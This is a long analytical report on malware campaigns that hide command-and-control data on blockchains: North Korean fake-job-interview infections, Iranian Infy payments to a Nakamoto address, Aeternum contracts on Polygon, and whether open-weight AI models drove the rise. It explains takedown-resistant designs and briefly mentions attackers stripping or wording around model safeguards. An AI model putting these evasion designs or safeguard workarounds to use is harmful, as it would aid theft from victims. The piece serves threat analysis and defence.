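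The infection happens during the technical assessment, when the candidate is asked to download a project from GitHub that contains malicious code. The request is not suspicious in itself, because employers often ask programmers to take a coding test. In another version, the candidate joins a video interview and sees a fake error message, and the supposed fix installs malware. ClearFake's operators used the same trick, known as ClickFix.

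The lure also helps the attackers because someone secretly looking for a new job may be reluctant to tell their employer's security staff about a strange coding test, even if they took it on a work laptop.

### From the coding test to the stolen passwords

Kojusner and colleagues traced how an infection unfolds. When the candidate runs the project, it starts a small JavaScript downloader, which the attackers often distribute in a package on npm. The downloader may collect basic information about the computer. It then fetches a second program, JADESNOW, from a smart contract on the BNB Smart Chain. The contract already held JADESNOW on 7 February 2025.

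JADESNOW is also a downloader. It reads data attached to Ethereum transactions, decrypts it and runs the resulting program in memory, which leaves fewer files for antivirus software to find. In this case the program was INVISIBLEFERRET, a backdoor that gives an attacker continuing remote access to a machine. INVISIBLEFERRET is usually written in Python, but the attackers had stored a JavaScript version on Ethereum.

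The backdoor connects to an ordinary C2 server and sends it the computer's name, the username and the operating system. It then waits in the background for instructions. The attackers can use it to run commands on the machine and copy files or whole folders.

Another version of the backdoor also tries to install Python, which it needs to run a separate password-stealing program. That program takes saved passwords, credit card details and session cookies from browsers such as Chrome and Edge. A session cookie keeps a user logged in to a website, so a thief who has one may be able to enter the account without a password. The program also targets the cryptocurrency wallets MetaMask and Phantom and password managers such as 1Password. It uploads everything in a ZIP file to the attackers' server and a private Telegram chat.

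| Program | Where the victim's machine gets it | What it contacts |
|---|---|---|
| First downloader | GitHub or npm | BNB Smart Chain, for JADESNOW |
| JADESNOW | Smart contract on the BNB Smart Chain | Ethereum, for INVISIBLEFERRET |
| INVISIBLEFERRET | Ethereum transaction | The attackers' server and, in one version, Ethereum for the password stealer |
| Password stealer | Ethereum transaction | The attackers' server and a Telegram chat |

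The blockchains therefore supply the middle stages of the infection, while the first and last stages depend on ordinary services that companies can withdraw. If the attackers lose their C2 server, they can store a new copy of the backdoor that points to a different server, but a machine that already has the old copy would presumably have to run JADESNOW again to get the new one.

North Korean operators were running fake interviews before they used blockchains. Before JADESNOW, the campaign relied on programs such as BEAVERTAIL, which also searches for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Google says infections involving JADESNOW have led to numerous cryptocurrency thefts, but it gives no total. It's hard to tell how many would have failed if the attackers had kept their programs on ordinary servers.

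Attackers may also have used the contract against people who never spoke to a fake recruiter. Kojusner and colleagues link the contract to a June 2025 incident in which attackers tampered with npm packages belonging to React Native Aria and GlueStack, two sets of ready-made components for building apps. Any developer who installed an affected package could have received the malicious code, so counting only fake interviews could understate the number of people whose machines read the contract.

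### Two blockchains and possibly two teams

Google said UNC5342 was the first state-backed group it had seen using EtherHiding. The Record's *North Korean hackers seen using blockchain to hide crypto-stealing malware* made the broader claim that this was the first known case of a nation-state adopting the technique.

The Google analysts were also surprised to find one group using two blockchains in the same infection. They suggested this might reflect "operational compartmentalization", with separate North Korean teams handling different parts of the attack. A spy agency might organize its hackers this way so that exposing one team would reveal less about the others.

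There is little evidence for separate teams beyond the split itself. Kojusner and colleagues also report that the attackers could switch JADESNOW from Ethereum to the BNB Smart Chain with one transaction. Switching reduced their fees and made the malware harder to analyse, so a single team would have had practical reasons to use both blockchains.

The stages are also closely linked. JADESNOW reads specific Ethereum transactions, so whoever updates the BNB contract must learn which ones from whoever posts them. Two teams could share a list, or one person could do both jobs. The ledger shows which accounts signed the transactions, but not how many people had the keys.

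### The route through Tron and Aptos

In September 2026, Chainalysis attributed to UNC5342 the arrangement Stannard had described, in which a pointer on Tron, or on Aptos as a fallback, leads to a transaction on the BNB Smart Chain. Chainalysis said the attackers used it to deliver malware that steals browser data, passwords and wallet information.

In Stannard's sample, the BNB transaction contained an encrypted program, whereas Chainalysis describes a transaction with encrypted server addresses. The attackers could deliver either one the same way, because a blockchain stores both as data. When they change the pointer on Tron, they must also change the one on Aptos, or any machine that falls back on Aptos will receive the old instructions.

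Chainalysis says that defenders would have to act on all three blockchains at once to disable the operation. If they persuade the companies that handle requests to the BNB Smart Chain to refuse requests for the malicious transaction, the attackers can post a replacement and change the pointer on Tron. If defenders then get requests for the Tron account refused, the malware switches to Aptos. Different companies may handle requests to each blockchain, so defenders could spend weeks blocking access to one blockchain while the attackers restore it on another.

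A single organization could cut off both routes just by blocking all access to the BNB Smart Chain. Blocking the pointer accounts on Tron and Aptos would also work, because the malware could not identify the BNB transaction to fetch. Acting on all three chains matters more for defenders who want to stop the campaign everywhere and cannot rely on every company to cooperate.

The arrangement also helped investigators connect attacks. Chainalysis used shared blockchain data to tie previously unattributed activity to UNC5342. The company says that attackers' wallets, contracts, payments and update histories can link campaigns that share no servers or domain names.

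For example, two pieces of malware might contact different servers but read the same Tron account. Only someone with that account's key can post from it, so whoever controls the account can direct the machines infected by either one. Other criminals could have copied the design after Ransom-ISAC published it, but they would have had little reason to copy the account, because its owner would then control their victims' machines.

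This reasoning shows that attacks share an operator, or at least a supplier. It doesn't show where that operator works.

### The evidence for a North Korean link

Kojusner and colleagues call UNC5342 a North Korean group without stating a confidence level or explaining how Google reached that judgement. They show that the attacks' lures and malware match those of a known campaign. These similarities are useful evidence, but other attackers can stage similar fake interviews or obtain the same malware.

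Crystal Intelligence makes a similar point about blockchain malware, writing that technical signatures "tell you what happened, not who did it". The firm therefore tried to find out who had funded the accounts that paid to post malware on the BNB Smart Chain, Tron, Ethereum and Aurora blockchains. It traced payments backward from those accounts through bridges, which are services that move cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. Investigators of a cryptocurrency theft normally work in the other direction, starting with the stolen coins and tracing where they go.

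In the fourth part of Stannard's series, published on 8 December 2025, Nick Smart and Andrii Sovershennyi reported that wallets in the campaign were directly connected to other North Korean thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges. Nine months later, Chainalysis attributed the Tron and Aptos route to UNC5342.

An unrelated criminal could copy the coding test in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to get the transaction fees paid from North Korean thieves' wallets. A direct transfer between two private wallets would be strong evidence of a connection, but a transfer through an exchange would be much weaker, because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same exchange wallet.

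The conclusion also rests on earlier judgements that North Korea carried out the other thefts, and if one of those is wrong, the link based on it fails too. But Google and Crystal Intelligence reached the same conclusion from different types of evidence, so North Korean operators probably run the campaign. It is less certain that every account in it belongs to the cluster Google calls UNC5342, because security companies draw the boundaries between North Korean groups differently, and those groups may share tools, accounts or staff.

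### Later reports in 2026

*Ethereum стал тайником для управляющих серверов хакеров КНДР* (Antipov, 29 September 2026) describes a newer method associated with Contagious Interview. The attackers encode the C2 server's IP address and port (a number that identifies a service on the machine) in the recipient address of an Ethereum transaction.

This works because an Ethereum address is 20 bytes long, while an ordinary IP address and port take up only six. The resulting address doesn't need an owner, since Ethereum accepts transactions to any correctly formatted address. The malware reads the recipient address and converts it back into a server address. JADESNOW, by contrast, uses the data attached to an Ethereum transaction and ignores the recipient.

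The Cerber ransomware had already hidden domain names in the recipient addresses of Bitcoin payments. Hiding data this way would make the attackers' transactions look more like ordinary payments, and an analyst who searched only for attached data would miss them.

Other groups have also approached developers with fake jobs. *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes one that the security company Proofpoint calls UNK_DeadDrop. Despite the group's name, the report does not establish that it used blockchain dead drops.

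UNK_DeadDrop used a remote-control program called Overlord, which reappeared in a later campaign. *UAT-12643* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a group that uses a version of Overlord with encrypted server addresses stored in Solana memos. The group probably targets cryptocurrency holders, owners of gaming accounts and people who use internet phone software. Its malware searches for documents with English, French, Spanish and Portuguese filenames, which suggests an interest in European victims. The researchers learned about the group's tools because the attackers had accidentally left a folder on their server open to the internet.

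Cisco Talos, Raghuprasad's employer, has only low confidence that UAT-12643 is aligned with North Korea. It cites UAT-12643's use of Overlord and a March 2026 report that the North Korean group Lazarus had used Solana memos in a similar way. Raghuprasad adds that other attackers also use both Overlord and the Solana technique. Neither is therefore a reliable sign of North Korean involvement. This evidence is much weaker than a trail of payments from known thefts, and a count that listed UAT-12643 simply as "North Korean" would hide that difference.

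### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in an attack that included a fake job interview. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that a Binance engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code during a second interview. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the process also included a virtual meeting with the fictitious company's supposed chief executive. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea denied responsibility.

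One article, Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), claims that the operation relied on public ledgers for command and control. The article is an AI-generated summary of a Chainalysis post. Its example is the route through Tron, Aptos and the BNB Smart Chain, which it attributes to "specific campaigns" without saying that the Binance thieves used it.

The other accounts do not support the connection. Greig's summary of Binance's findings mentions fake interviews, malicious downloads and a compromised internal AI tool, but no malware stored on a blockchain. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor based on blockchain activity in the hours afterward. That activity can help identify the thieves, but it does not show how the malware inside Binance received its commands.

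Basis Desk also cites Chainalysis's figure of $14.3 million in verified losses from dozens of earlier North Korean recruitment attacks over 18 months. That is the closest available estimate of what fake interviews had earned before Binance, though it does not separate attacks that used blockchain dead drops from those that used ordinary servers.

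## What have Iranian and Russian-speaking groups done with it?

Iranian operators have hidden directions to their servers in Bitcoin payments. Chainalysis suspects a group linked to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. The payments go to an address historically associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and the address's owner has no part in the attacks. Russian-speaking criminals rent out malware that finds its servers through smart contracts on the Polygon blockchain.

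### Payments to a famous address

Anyone can send bitcoin to any address without the owner's consent. The payment then appears in the address's public history, along with any data the sender attached. The Iranian operators use this history to pass directions to their malware, which looks up the famous address, finds the operators' payments among the others and decodes the data attached to them.

As with Glupteba, one new payment redirects every infected machine to a new server, because they all check the same place. A machine that is switched off will get the new directions the next time it checks. The operators can't recover money they send to someone else's address, so they have good reason to keep the payments small.

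An address of their own would work just as well technically, but a famous one gives them some cover. People have sent small payments to addresses associated with Nakamoto for years, often as a tribute, so another payment attracts little attention. Security companies also can't treat the address itself as criminal property.

Other people's payments also cause the operators a problem, because the malware has to distinguish them from the operators' own. It could check who sent each payment or look for data in a particular format. If it checked only the format, a researcher who had worked out the encoding could send a payment that redirected the infected machines to a sinkhole. A well-designed smart contract avoids this weakness because only its owner can change the data.

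### Infy and its Tornado malware

채 does not name the malware or the group. The closest match in other reports is Infy, also known as Prince of Persia, which has spied on Iranian dissidents for about two decades. Palmer (2026) says in *Iranian Hacking Group Found Hosting C2 Infrastructure in the US* that the group also targets companies and public bodies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Its malware can steal documents, take screenshots and record sound through the infected device.

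The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Tomer Bar, then at the security company SafeBreach, had found a new version of Infy's malware that used blockchain data. The malware, called Tornado version 51, appears to have reached victims in compressed files that exploited a flaw in the program WinRAR. Tornado can find its server's domain name either by generating names with an algorithm or by decoding names from a blockchain. Bar assumed this let the attackers choose new domains without updating Tornado.

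*Iran's APTs and the U.S. Enterprise in 2026* (2026), a profile by the threat intelligence company KELA, identifies the blockchain as Bitcoin. It says Tornado decodes text from several parts of a transaction, including OP_RETURN, the field that Glupteba's operators used in 2019. This is very close to the method Chainalysis describes, so Infy is probably the group Chainalysis meant. The match is not certain because KELA does not mention Nakamoto's address.

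KELA also calls the method a kind of domain generation, which could mean that the malware calculates domain names from payments made by strangers. The attackers would then not need to write anything to the ledger, so there would be no malicious write to count. Tornado's use of OP_RETURN makes this less likely, because that field holds data the sender chose to attach.

A later account, *Iranian-backed APT C2 in U.S.* (gHale, 2026), refers to "blockchain-based exfiltration", which would mean that Infy sends stolen data out through a blockchain. This is probably a mistake, because The Hacker News and KELA both describe Tornado getting its server names from the blockchain and sending stolen data through Telegram or an ordinary server. A Bitcoin transaction also has little room for stolen files, and anyone could read them there.

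Infy's operation seems to be small. KELA says SafeBreach's study of the group's servers in late 2025 found at least 46 distinct victims in more than 20 countries. But KELA also gives totals of 22 for the United States, 21 for Russia and 18 for Germany, which add up to 61. The figures may count different things, such as machines and organizations. Either way, Infy has far fewer known victims than a campaign like ClearFake, which relied on thousands of hacked web pages.

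### Why analysts suspect the Iranian state

The Bitcoin ledger doesn't show who sent a payment or which country they were in, and the encoded data means little without a copy of the malware. The case against Iran therefore depends mostly on evidence from outside the blockchain.

Part of that evidence is that Tornado builds on the code of Foudre and Tonnerre, two older malware programs that researchers already associated with Infy. Other attackers could have stolen or copied the code, so the resemblance is not enough by itself.

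The decoding method links particular payments to the malware. If Tornado's code turns the data in a payment into a domain name, and a Tornado server answers at that domain, the match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. An analyst can then be confident that the payment belongs to the campaign, but still won't know who runs it.

The servers connect the campaign to Infy's earlier work. According to Palmer, information inside Tornado led researchers to a server at a US hosting company. gHale reports that Bar, who now works for the security company Semperis, discovered the new infrastructure in August 2026 and found active servers for Foudre, Tonnerre and Tornado. An outsider who had copied only Tornado would have had no obvious reason to run servers for the older programs.

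*Prince of Persia* (Fadda, 2026) describes separate work by Whisper Security, which mapped 58 domains that Infy had registered but not yet connected to any IP address. Infy could activate them as new C2 servers when needed. This reserve shows that Infy still depends on ordinary domain names, which registrars can suspend.

The timing of Infy's activity links it more strongly to Iran. The group stopped maintaining its servers on 8 January 2026, the day the government shut down the country's internet. It began preparing new ones on 25 or 26 January, depending on the account, before the government relaxed the restrictions on 27 January.

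The Hacker News called this "concrete evidence" of state backing. The restart is stronger evidence of that than the first date, because it suggests that the operators had internet access, or advance notice, that most Iranians lacked. The first date mainly suggests that they were in Iran, since a blackout would also have stopped an ordinary criminal working in Tehran.

KELA also notes that when researchers redirected Infy's traffic to their own servers in 2016, the Telecommunication Company of Iran blocked and rerouted it to protect the group. It's hard to see how a private criminal could have arranged that.

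This evidence makes a good case that the Iranian state supports Infy, but not that the Ministry of Intelligence runs it. KELA wrote in July 2026 that no one had publicly attributed the group to a specific service. Two months later, Chainalysis linked its suspects to the ministry, but its article gives no reason for choosing the ministry over the Revolutionary Guards, who also have hacking groups.

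Iranian groups' use of criminal tools makes such judgements harder. Check Point Research finds that some actors linked to the ministry now use criminals' malware and infrastructure, whereas earlier Iranian groups mostly pretended to be criminals. An analyst who relied on the malware alone could mistake a government operation for ordinary crime, or the reverse.

The reports on Infy are also not all independent. Bar was responsible for both the SafeBreach and Semperis findings, and KELA relies partly on SafeBreach's data. Whisper Security's map of the domains helps corroborate the findings about the servers, but not those about the Bitcoin payments. None of these reports describes a trail of funds like the one Crystal Intelligence followed from North Korean thefts.

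According to gHale, Infy showed no publicly identified activity from March 2026, after the war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February, until Bar found its new servers in August. Yet Chainalysis says that North Korean and Iranian groups made up about two-thirds of newly observed activity in the second quarter, which falls within that gap. Infy may have kept sending payments while its servers went undetected, North Korea may have accounted for most of that share, or Chainalysis may be referring to a different Iranian group.

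### Contracts for rent on Polygon

Chainalysis reportedly found that the Russian-speaking criminals also rent malware to other criminals. The service uses smart contracts on Polygon to show infected machines where to connect. One wallet manages many of these contracts, with separate ones for different customers or campaigns.

Separate contracts let the service move one customer's machines to a new server without affecting anyone else's. They also limit the damage if researchers discover a customer's malware, since that malware points to only part of the business. But investigators can use the shared wallet to link the contracts, which removes some of this protection.

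The arrangement also gives the service considerable power over its customers, because whoever controls the wallet could cut off a customer who stopped paying or take over their machines. Customers rely less on hosting companies, but they become dependent on another criminal.

Chainalysis reportedly also linked addresses in the network to scam tokens and clipboard hijacking. A scam token is a cryptocurrency created to cheat its buyers. Clipboard hijackers are malware that targets people who copy and paste cryptocurrency addresses, which are too long for most people to type. When a victim copies an address to make a payment, the malware replaces it with the attacker's address, which the victim then pastes. Unless the victim notices, the money goes to the attacker and is usually impossible to recover.

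These links suggest that the people around the service make money in several ways. They don't show whether the owners run the scams themselves or only provide the infrastructure to customers who do.

### Aeternum, a similar product for sale

채 does not name the rental service, but it resembles Aeternum, the botnet on Polygon whose operators write commands into smart contracts. Aeternum is a loader, a program that installs other malware on an infected machine. Its seller began advertising it on underground forums in December 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Aeternum Botnet Loader Employs Polygon Blockchain C&C to Boost Resilience*. The news aggregator Briefly, in its summary of that article, gives the price as $200 for a lifetime licence.

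Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* (2026) describes the seller's documentation and screenshots, one of which shows a control panel with 13 contracts. One contract is labelled "Clipper", a common name for a clipboard hijacker, and others have labels such as "ps1" and "Get Sys Info DLL". Unit 42 found a single Aeternum sample that contacted 22 contracts. Malware installed by this sample sent the attackers a report in which Unit 42 found Russian text.

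Aeternum and the rental service Chainalysis describes share a blockchain, a language and an interest in clipboard hijacking, and both use many contracts. But they may not be the same business. Aeternum sells lifetime licences, and buyers can control the contracts from their own wallets, whereas in the rental service one wallet manages contracts for different customers or campaigns. The 13 contracts in Aeternum's panel seem to hold different types of malware for a single operator, so each contract does not necessarily represent a separate customer.

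Unit 42 concludes that a single group is refining Aeternum, because the contracts it examined share the same structure and main functions. A single group could be developing it, but Qrator Labs says the seller also offers the full source code, so a buyer could create contracts with the same features. Although the similarities are a good way to recognize Aeternum, they don't reliably distinguish one user from another.

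Qrator Labs presents Aeternum as a botnet with no traditional servers to seize, but Unit 42's samples relied partly on conventional online services. One downloaded malicious code from GitHub and sent information about the infected machine to Telegram. Another installed a remote-control program and a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn money for the attacker, and sent data to an ordinary server. Takedowns could still remove the GitHub files, the Telegram account and the server.

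Aeternum's encryption is also weak. Unit 42 could decrypt a command using only the contract's address and the encrypted text. Both are public, so anyone who understands the method can do the same.

It is hard to tell how widely criminals use Aeternum. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, had recorded more than 29,000 detections by 4 June 2026, but one machine can trigger many detections, and the total covers only the company's own customers.

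Polygon contracts are not a reliable sign that the Russian-speaking service is involved, because other criminals use them too. AMBCrypto reports on research by the security company Group-IB into one example, a ransomware program called DeadLock.

### Russian-speaking criminals and the Russian state

The full headline on Uko's article attributes the rise in attacks to "Iranian and North Korean state actors, Russia-linked groups", which readers could easily take to mean that three governments were responsible. The article's description uses the more careful phrase "state-linked and criminal groups", and Chainalysis names only North Korea and Iran as states in its summary.

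채 describes the people behind the rental service as Russian-speaking criminals. Their language doesn't establish who employs them or which country they live in, since millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and elsewhere speak Russian. Russian text in a program is also weak evidence of where its developer lives, because a developer can copy it from someone else's code or add it to mislead investigators.

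The Russian state does use criminals, so the possibility isn't far-fetched. Google Cloud reports that Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, has used malware from criminal communities for spying and sabotage in Ukraine. It also reports that the RomCom group, which used to concentrate on crime, has spied on the Ukrainian government since 2022.

The activity researchers have reported on Polygon looks like ordinary crime. Clipboard hijackers, scam tokens and cryptocurrency miners make money but are of little use to a spy. The reports on Aeternum and the rental service contain no evidence of state direction, such as victims whom Russian intelligence wanted to watch, or orders or payments from an official.

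A government could also be a customer of the business without directing it. If Sandworm or an Iranian group rented a contract, the ledger would still show the same wallet updating it. Chainalysis might then count a government's activity as criminal, or count a criminal service as state-linked because one customer worked for a government. This is another reason to treat the state-linked shares as estimates.

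### What a customer needs to know

Aeternum's buyers get a web-based control panel, so they don't have to write and connect their own contracts as UNC5142's developers did. According to Qrator Labs, the operator chooses a contract and a type of command, enters the web address of the malware to install and clicks a button. The panel then posts the transaction. The seller claims that every infected machine that is online receives the command within two or three minutes.

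The seller says that $1 pays for 100 to 150 commands, or about a cent each, far less than UNC5342 paid for its updates on the BNB Smart Chain. Aeternum also includes a tool that checks the malware against 37 antivirus products before the buyer releases it. In the seller's screenshots, only 12 of them detected it, though the seller had an incentive to choose a favorable result.

Qrator Labs says these costs reduce the barrier to running a durable botnet to "essentially nothing". This goes too far, because a buyer still has to get the malware onto people's computers and make money from it without getting caught. Chainalysis reportedly makes a more defensible claim, that renting gives small attackers with limited skills access to infrastructure like that of state-linked groups. Renting doesn't give them UNC5342's fake companies and recruiters or Infy's two decades of experience.

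A customer doesn't need an AI model for any of this. Neither Qrator Labs nor Unit 42 describes AI as part of Aeternum, although its operator goes by the name LenAI. The developer may have used a model to help write the code, but buyers would benefit just as much if a person had written all of it. Once one competent programmer has built the contracts and the control panel, hundreds of people who couldn't build them themselves can use them, and each command they send adds another malicious write to the ledger.

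## Did open-weight AI models cause the rise?

Chainalysis argues, mainly from the timing, that open-weight models contributed to the rise. Attackers made about two malicious writes a day before the middle of 2025 and about 11 a day afterwards. Chainalysis separates the two periods at the launch of powerful Chinese models that "place no restrictions on generating malicious code".

According to 채, the company also argues that the models could have had this effect by reducing the expertise an attacker needs to build C2 infrastructure. Someone who knows how to steal passwords may not know how to write a smart contract or make malware query a blockchain and decode the answer. A capable model can write each of these parts and explain how to connect them, and a model with few limits is unlikely to refuse.

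A shortage of blockchain programming skills may explain why the technique stayed rare for so long after 2013, even though its advantages were public and updates were cheap. If so, models that supplied those skills in mid-2025 would have removed the obstacle.

### The models of July 2025

Chainalysis doesn't name a model in its summary of the findings, and says it cannot identify a specific one from its measurements. Three large releases from July 2025 fit its description: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (11 July), Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder (22 July) and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 (28 July). All three companies promoted their models for programming and for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, running code and correcting its own mistakes.

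The phrase "no restrictions" is probably an overstatement. Claims Journal notes that hackers can remove safeguards from open-weight models, which implies that the models have some. But an attacker who can remove the safeguards, or word a request to get around them, doesn't need a model built without any.

The date is also less distinctive than it seems, because Chinese companies released notable open-weight models throughout 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and an improved version in May, Alibaba released Qwen3 in April, and MiniMax released MiniMax-M1 in June. If malicious writes had started to climb in any of those months, an analyst could have linked the increase to a recent release.

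The July models were better suited to programming than R1, as Chainalysis could point out, but R1 could already write a simple smart contract. If that skill was what attackers lacked, the rise should have begun in early 2025.

The timing also cannot show whether any effect came from Chinese or American models, or from open-weight or closed ones. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and the closed model GPT-5 two days later. An attacker who became more productive that summer could have been using any of these kinds of model.

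### Why an attacker might want a private model

Attackers have a reason to choose open-weight models over closed ones, which is the control and privacy that Vitaly Kamluk described to Bloomberg. The provider of a closed model can see attackers' requests and close their accounts.

This independence can be expensive. The full version of Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. An attacker could rent suitable machines or pay a company that hosts the model, but that company could cut them off too. Smaller open-weight models run on a single good computer but are less capable.

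Closed providers can't always keep people out, either. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese AI companies reach American models through proxies known as "transfer stations", and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The advisory is about companies that copy the abilities of rival models, not about malware. But a criminal could presumably buy access in a similar way, so attackers did not have to wait for a good open-weight model.

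Kamluk's point also matters for evidence about which models attackers use. A closed provider can catch customers who are writing malware and publish what it finds, but outsiders can't read the records of a model on a private machine. If attackers did use open-weight models, there might be very little direct evidence of it, so the lack of such evidence counts only weakly against Chainalysis's explanation.

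But control and privacy help with writing any type of malware, so they don't explain why attackers would put their instructions on a blockchain instead of in a Telegram profile. If the models had simply led to more malware, dead drops on ordinary websites should have multiplied too. Chainalysis counted only blockchain writes, so its figures can't show whether that happened.

### What Chainalysis could not show

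Eric Jardine of Chainalysis described a "clear point-in-time association" between the models' release and the rise. He could not show that the attackers had used the models.

Jardine's answer leaves open the possibility that AI had no effect. That makes it a more important qualification than the company's statement that it cannot prove AI alone was responsible, which could leave readers thinking that AI was certainly one of the causes.

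A ledger entry looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the data in it. Investigators would need other evidence to tell the difference, such as an attacker's computer with a record of requests to a model, or signs in the malware that a model wrote it.

Several headlines left out this uncertainty. Claims Journal ran the Bloomberg story under the heading "AI Fuels 440% Surge", and the story opens by stating as fact that open-source AI is making it easier for hackers to hide code on blockchains. The full headline of International Business Times' *Hackers Are Hiding More Malware Instructions On Blockchains* (2026) says AI "has helped drive" the surge, and the subheading treats it as established that attackers need less skill. The article itself is more careful and describes a 440% increase "since the emergence" of the models.

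### Attackers who started earlier

The North Korean group UNC5342 had placed its first malicious program in a smart contract by 7 February 2025, only 18 days after R1 was released and five months before Kimi K2 was. By then the group had also written a downloader and set up the contract, so it had probably begun planning before R1 came out.

Criminals had also built fairly elaborate systems by then. UNC5142 moved to its three-contract system in November 2024. Its developers may have used older AI models, but they did not need the ones that Chainalysis blames.

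These cases show that capable groups could adopt the technique without the July models, but they don't rule out that the models had an effect later. The 440% figure measures how often attackers write to blockchains, and a group that started in February could have become much more active in August with a model's help.

How much a model would help depends on how difficult the work is, and the blockchain part is fairly easy. Kojusner and colleagues call it "straightforward", since it only requires calling a custom smart contract. UNC5342's malware read its data through public websites for searching the ledger. A free developer key was enough for at least one of those sites, despite strict limits on the key's use.

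The ClearFake contract that Trend Micro analysed is simple. An experienced programmer could write something like it in an afternoon using public documentation, and a model might save that programmer a few hours.

Such a contract also looks harmless, because legitimate developers have many reasons to store text that only the owner can change. A closed model would probably write one if asked. The absence of safeguards matters much more for writing the password stealer than for writing the contract that stores the address where it sends the passwords.

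### Who gained from a lower barrier?

Beginners do not seem to be behind most of the rise, though they would gain more from an AI model than experienced programmers would. By the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of newly observed activity. UNC5342 can invent employers and maintain multi-stage malware, and Infy, the most likely match for Chainalysis's Iranian group, has about two decades of experience.

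If state-linked groups made two-thirds of the later writes and no more than half of the earlier ones, everyone else added only about two or three of the nine extra writes a day. Even if AI caused all of those two or three, new or less skilled criminals could account for only about a fifth to a third of the rise.

A model might let beginners in state groups, such as North Korean teams, do work that once needed a specialist, which would support part of the argument. But those beginners, unlike an isolated criminal, can already learn from colleagues who have built such systems.

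In Bloomberg's story, Chainalysis attributes the attacks' larger scale to AI models and their greater sophistication to state involvement. But its own figures suggest that state-linked groups are also responsible for much of the scale. A few well-staffed organizations could have produced most of the additional writes just by deciding to use blockchains more.

### More output from skilled teams

AI could have contributed by helping skilled attackers do more, which would fit these figures better. TRM Labs' *Artificial intelligence* argues that, for crime in general, AI lets one operator reach far more victims and automates work that used to need a large team. TRM Labs sells blockchain intelligence, as Chainalysis does, so it has a similar interest in the subject.

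Chainalysis has described the same effect in another type of attack, where thieves search smart contracts for flaws that let them steal the money inside. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* quotes the company as saying that a skilled analyst might once have spent days on a single contract. AI models can now do part of that work on thousands.

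Research on malware provides some support for this. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Unit 42's findings that AI speeds up development but does not make the resulting malware more likely to succeed. More malware could still increase the number of malicious writes, even if its success rate stays the same, because Chainalysis counts a write whether or not it leads to a theft.

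UNC5342's contract shows how that might happen. Kojusner and colleagues compared its updates and found that the attackers kept the same code for launching the next program but frequently replaced the program itself with a newly obfuscated version, scrambled to make it harder to recognize or analyse. Each replacement required another write. A team that used AI to produce new versions every day, along with more fake employers and coding tests, could make many more writes without recruiting anyone.

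This would also fit Chainalysis's count of at least 15 campaigns, which suggests that much of the rise came from frequent updates or from campaigns with several contracts. But attackers don't need AI to update often. Ordinary programs have scrambled JavaScript automatically for years, and a short script can post the result to a blockchain. Either AI or ordinary automation could therefore explain a faster pace.

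The size of the rise is harder to explain through AI alone. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many AI-enabled attacks as a year earlier. Malicious blockchain writes increased more than fivefold. The two counts measure different things and cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the spread of AI were the main cause, it is unclear why malicious writes grew so much faster than attacks known to involve AI.

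### Other explanations and what they predict

Other changes around the middle of 2025, or during the following year, could coincide with the rise in the same way. The ledgers record the date of every write and the account that made it, so analysts with a full list of malicious accounts could look for the pattern expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| AI reduced the skill needed | Many new, mostly small operators whose first writes come after July 2025 |
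| AI raised skilled teams' output | Established operators posting new programs much more often after July 2025 |
| Imitation after publicity | New operators appearing soon after major reports and copying the designs in them |
| Rented infrastructure | A few wallets or sellers behind many nearly identical contracts |
| Low fees | More writes when fees fall, and a move to cheaper blockchains |
| Pressure from takedowns | New addresses posted shortly after defenders block the old ones |
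| Better detection | Newly discovered accounts that contain many writes from before July 2025 |

Imitation is plausible because researchers have published detailed explanations of the technique. Guardio's report came out in October 2023, and the Smargaft botnet was using a smart contract in 2024. Google published two studies in October 2025, and Ransom-ISAC described the route through Tron and Aptos that autumn. Imitation would be a good candidate explanation if most of the rise came after the 2025 reports, but those reports came too late to have started it if writes had already jumped by August 2025. Chainalysis's two averages can't distinguish these cases, but monthly totals could.

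The technique could also have spread privately, with other North Korean teams adopting it on colleagues' advice after UNC5342 showed that it worked. That would fit the growth in the state-linked share and would not require a published report or a new AI model. If so, the ledger might show shared wallets or similar code in the new campaigns, though AI could also produce similar code.

Rented infrastructure gives less skilled criminals the same help that Chainalysis attributes to AI. But Aeternum's seller began advertising only in December 2025, so that product cannot explain any rise before then. Rental also doesn't explain the state-linked share well, unless government groups rent infrastructure too.

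Low fees make frequent updates practical, but they don't explain a sudden change well because fees were already low. Fees on the BNB Smart Chain seem to have fallen during 2025, from an average of $1.37 per update for UNC5342 to about $0.15 in the campaign Stannard described, though some of the difference may come from the amount of data stored. At about five updates a month, the saving would be around $6, which is unlikely to have changed the plans of a group that steals cryptocurrency for a government.

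Fees may influence attackers' choice of blockchain more strongly. But if attackers switched to a cheaper one, the totals for each blockchain would change, while the overall number of writes might not.

Takedowns give attackers a more direct reason to use blockchains than open-weight models do, and Raghuprasad attributes the shift mainly to takedowns. ClearFake's operators turned to smart contracts after Cloudflare blocked their accounts, long before the July models existed.

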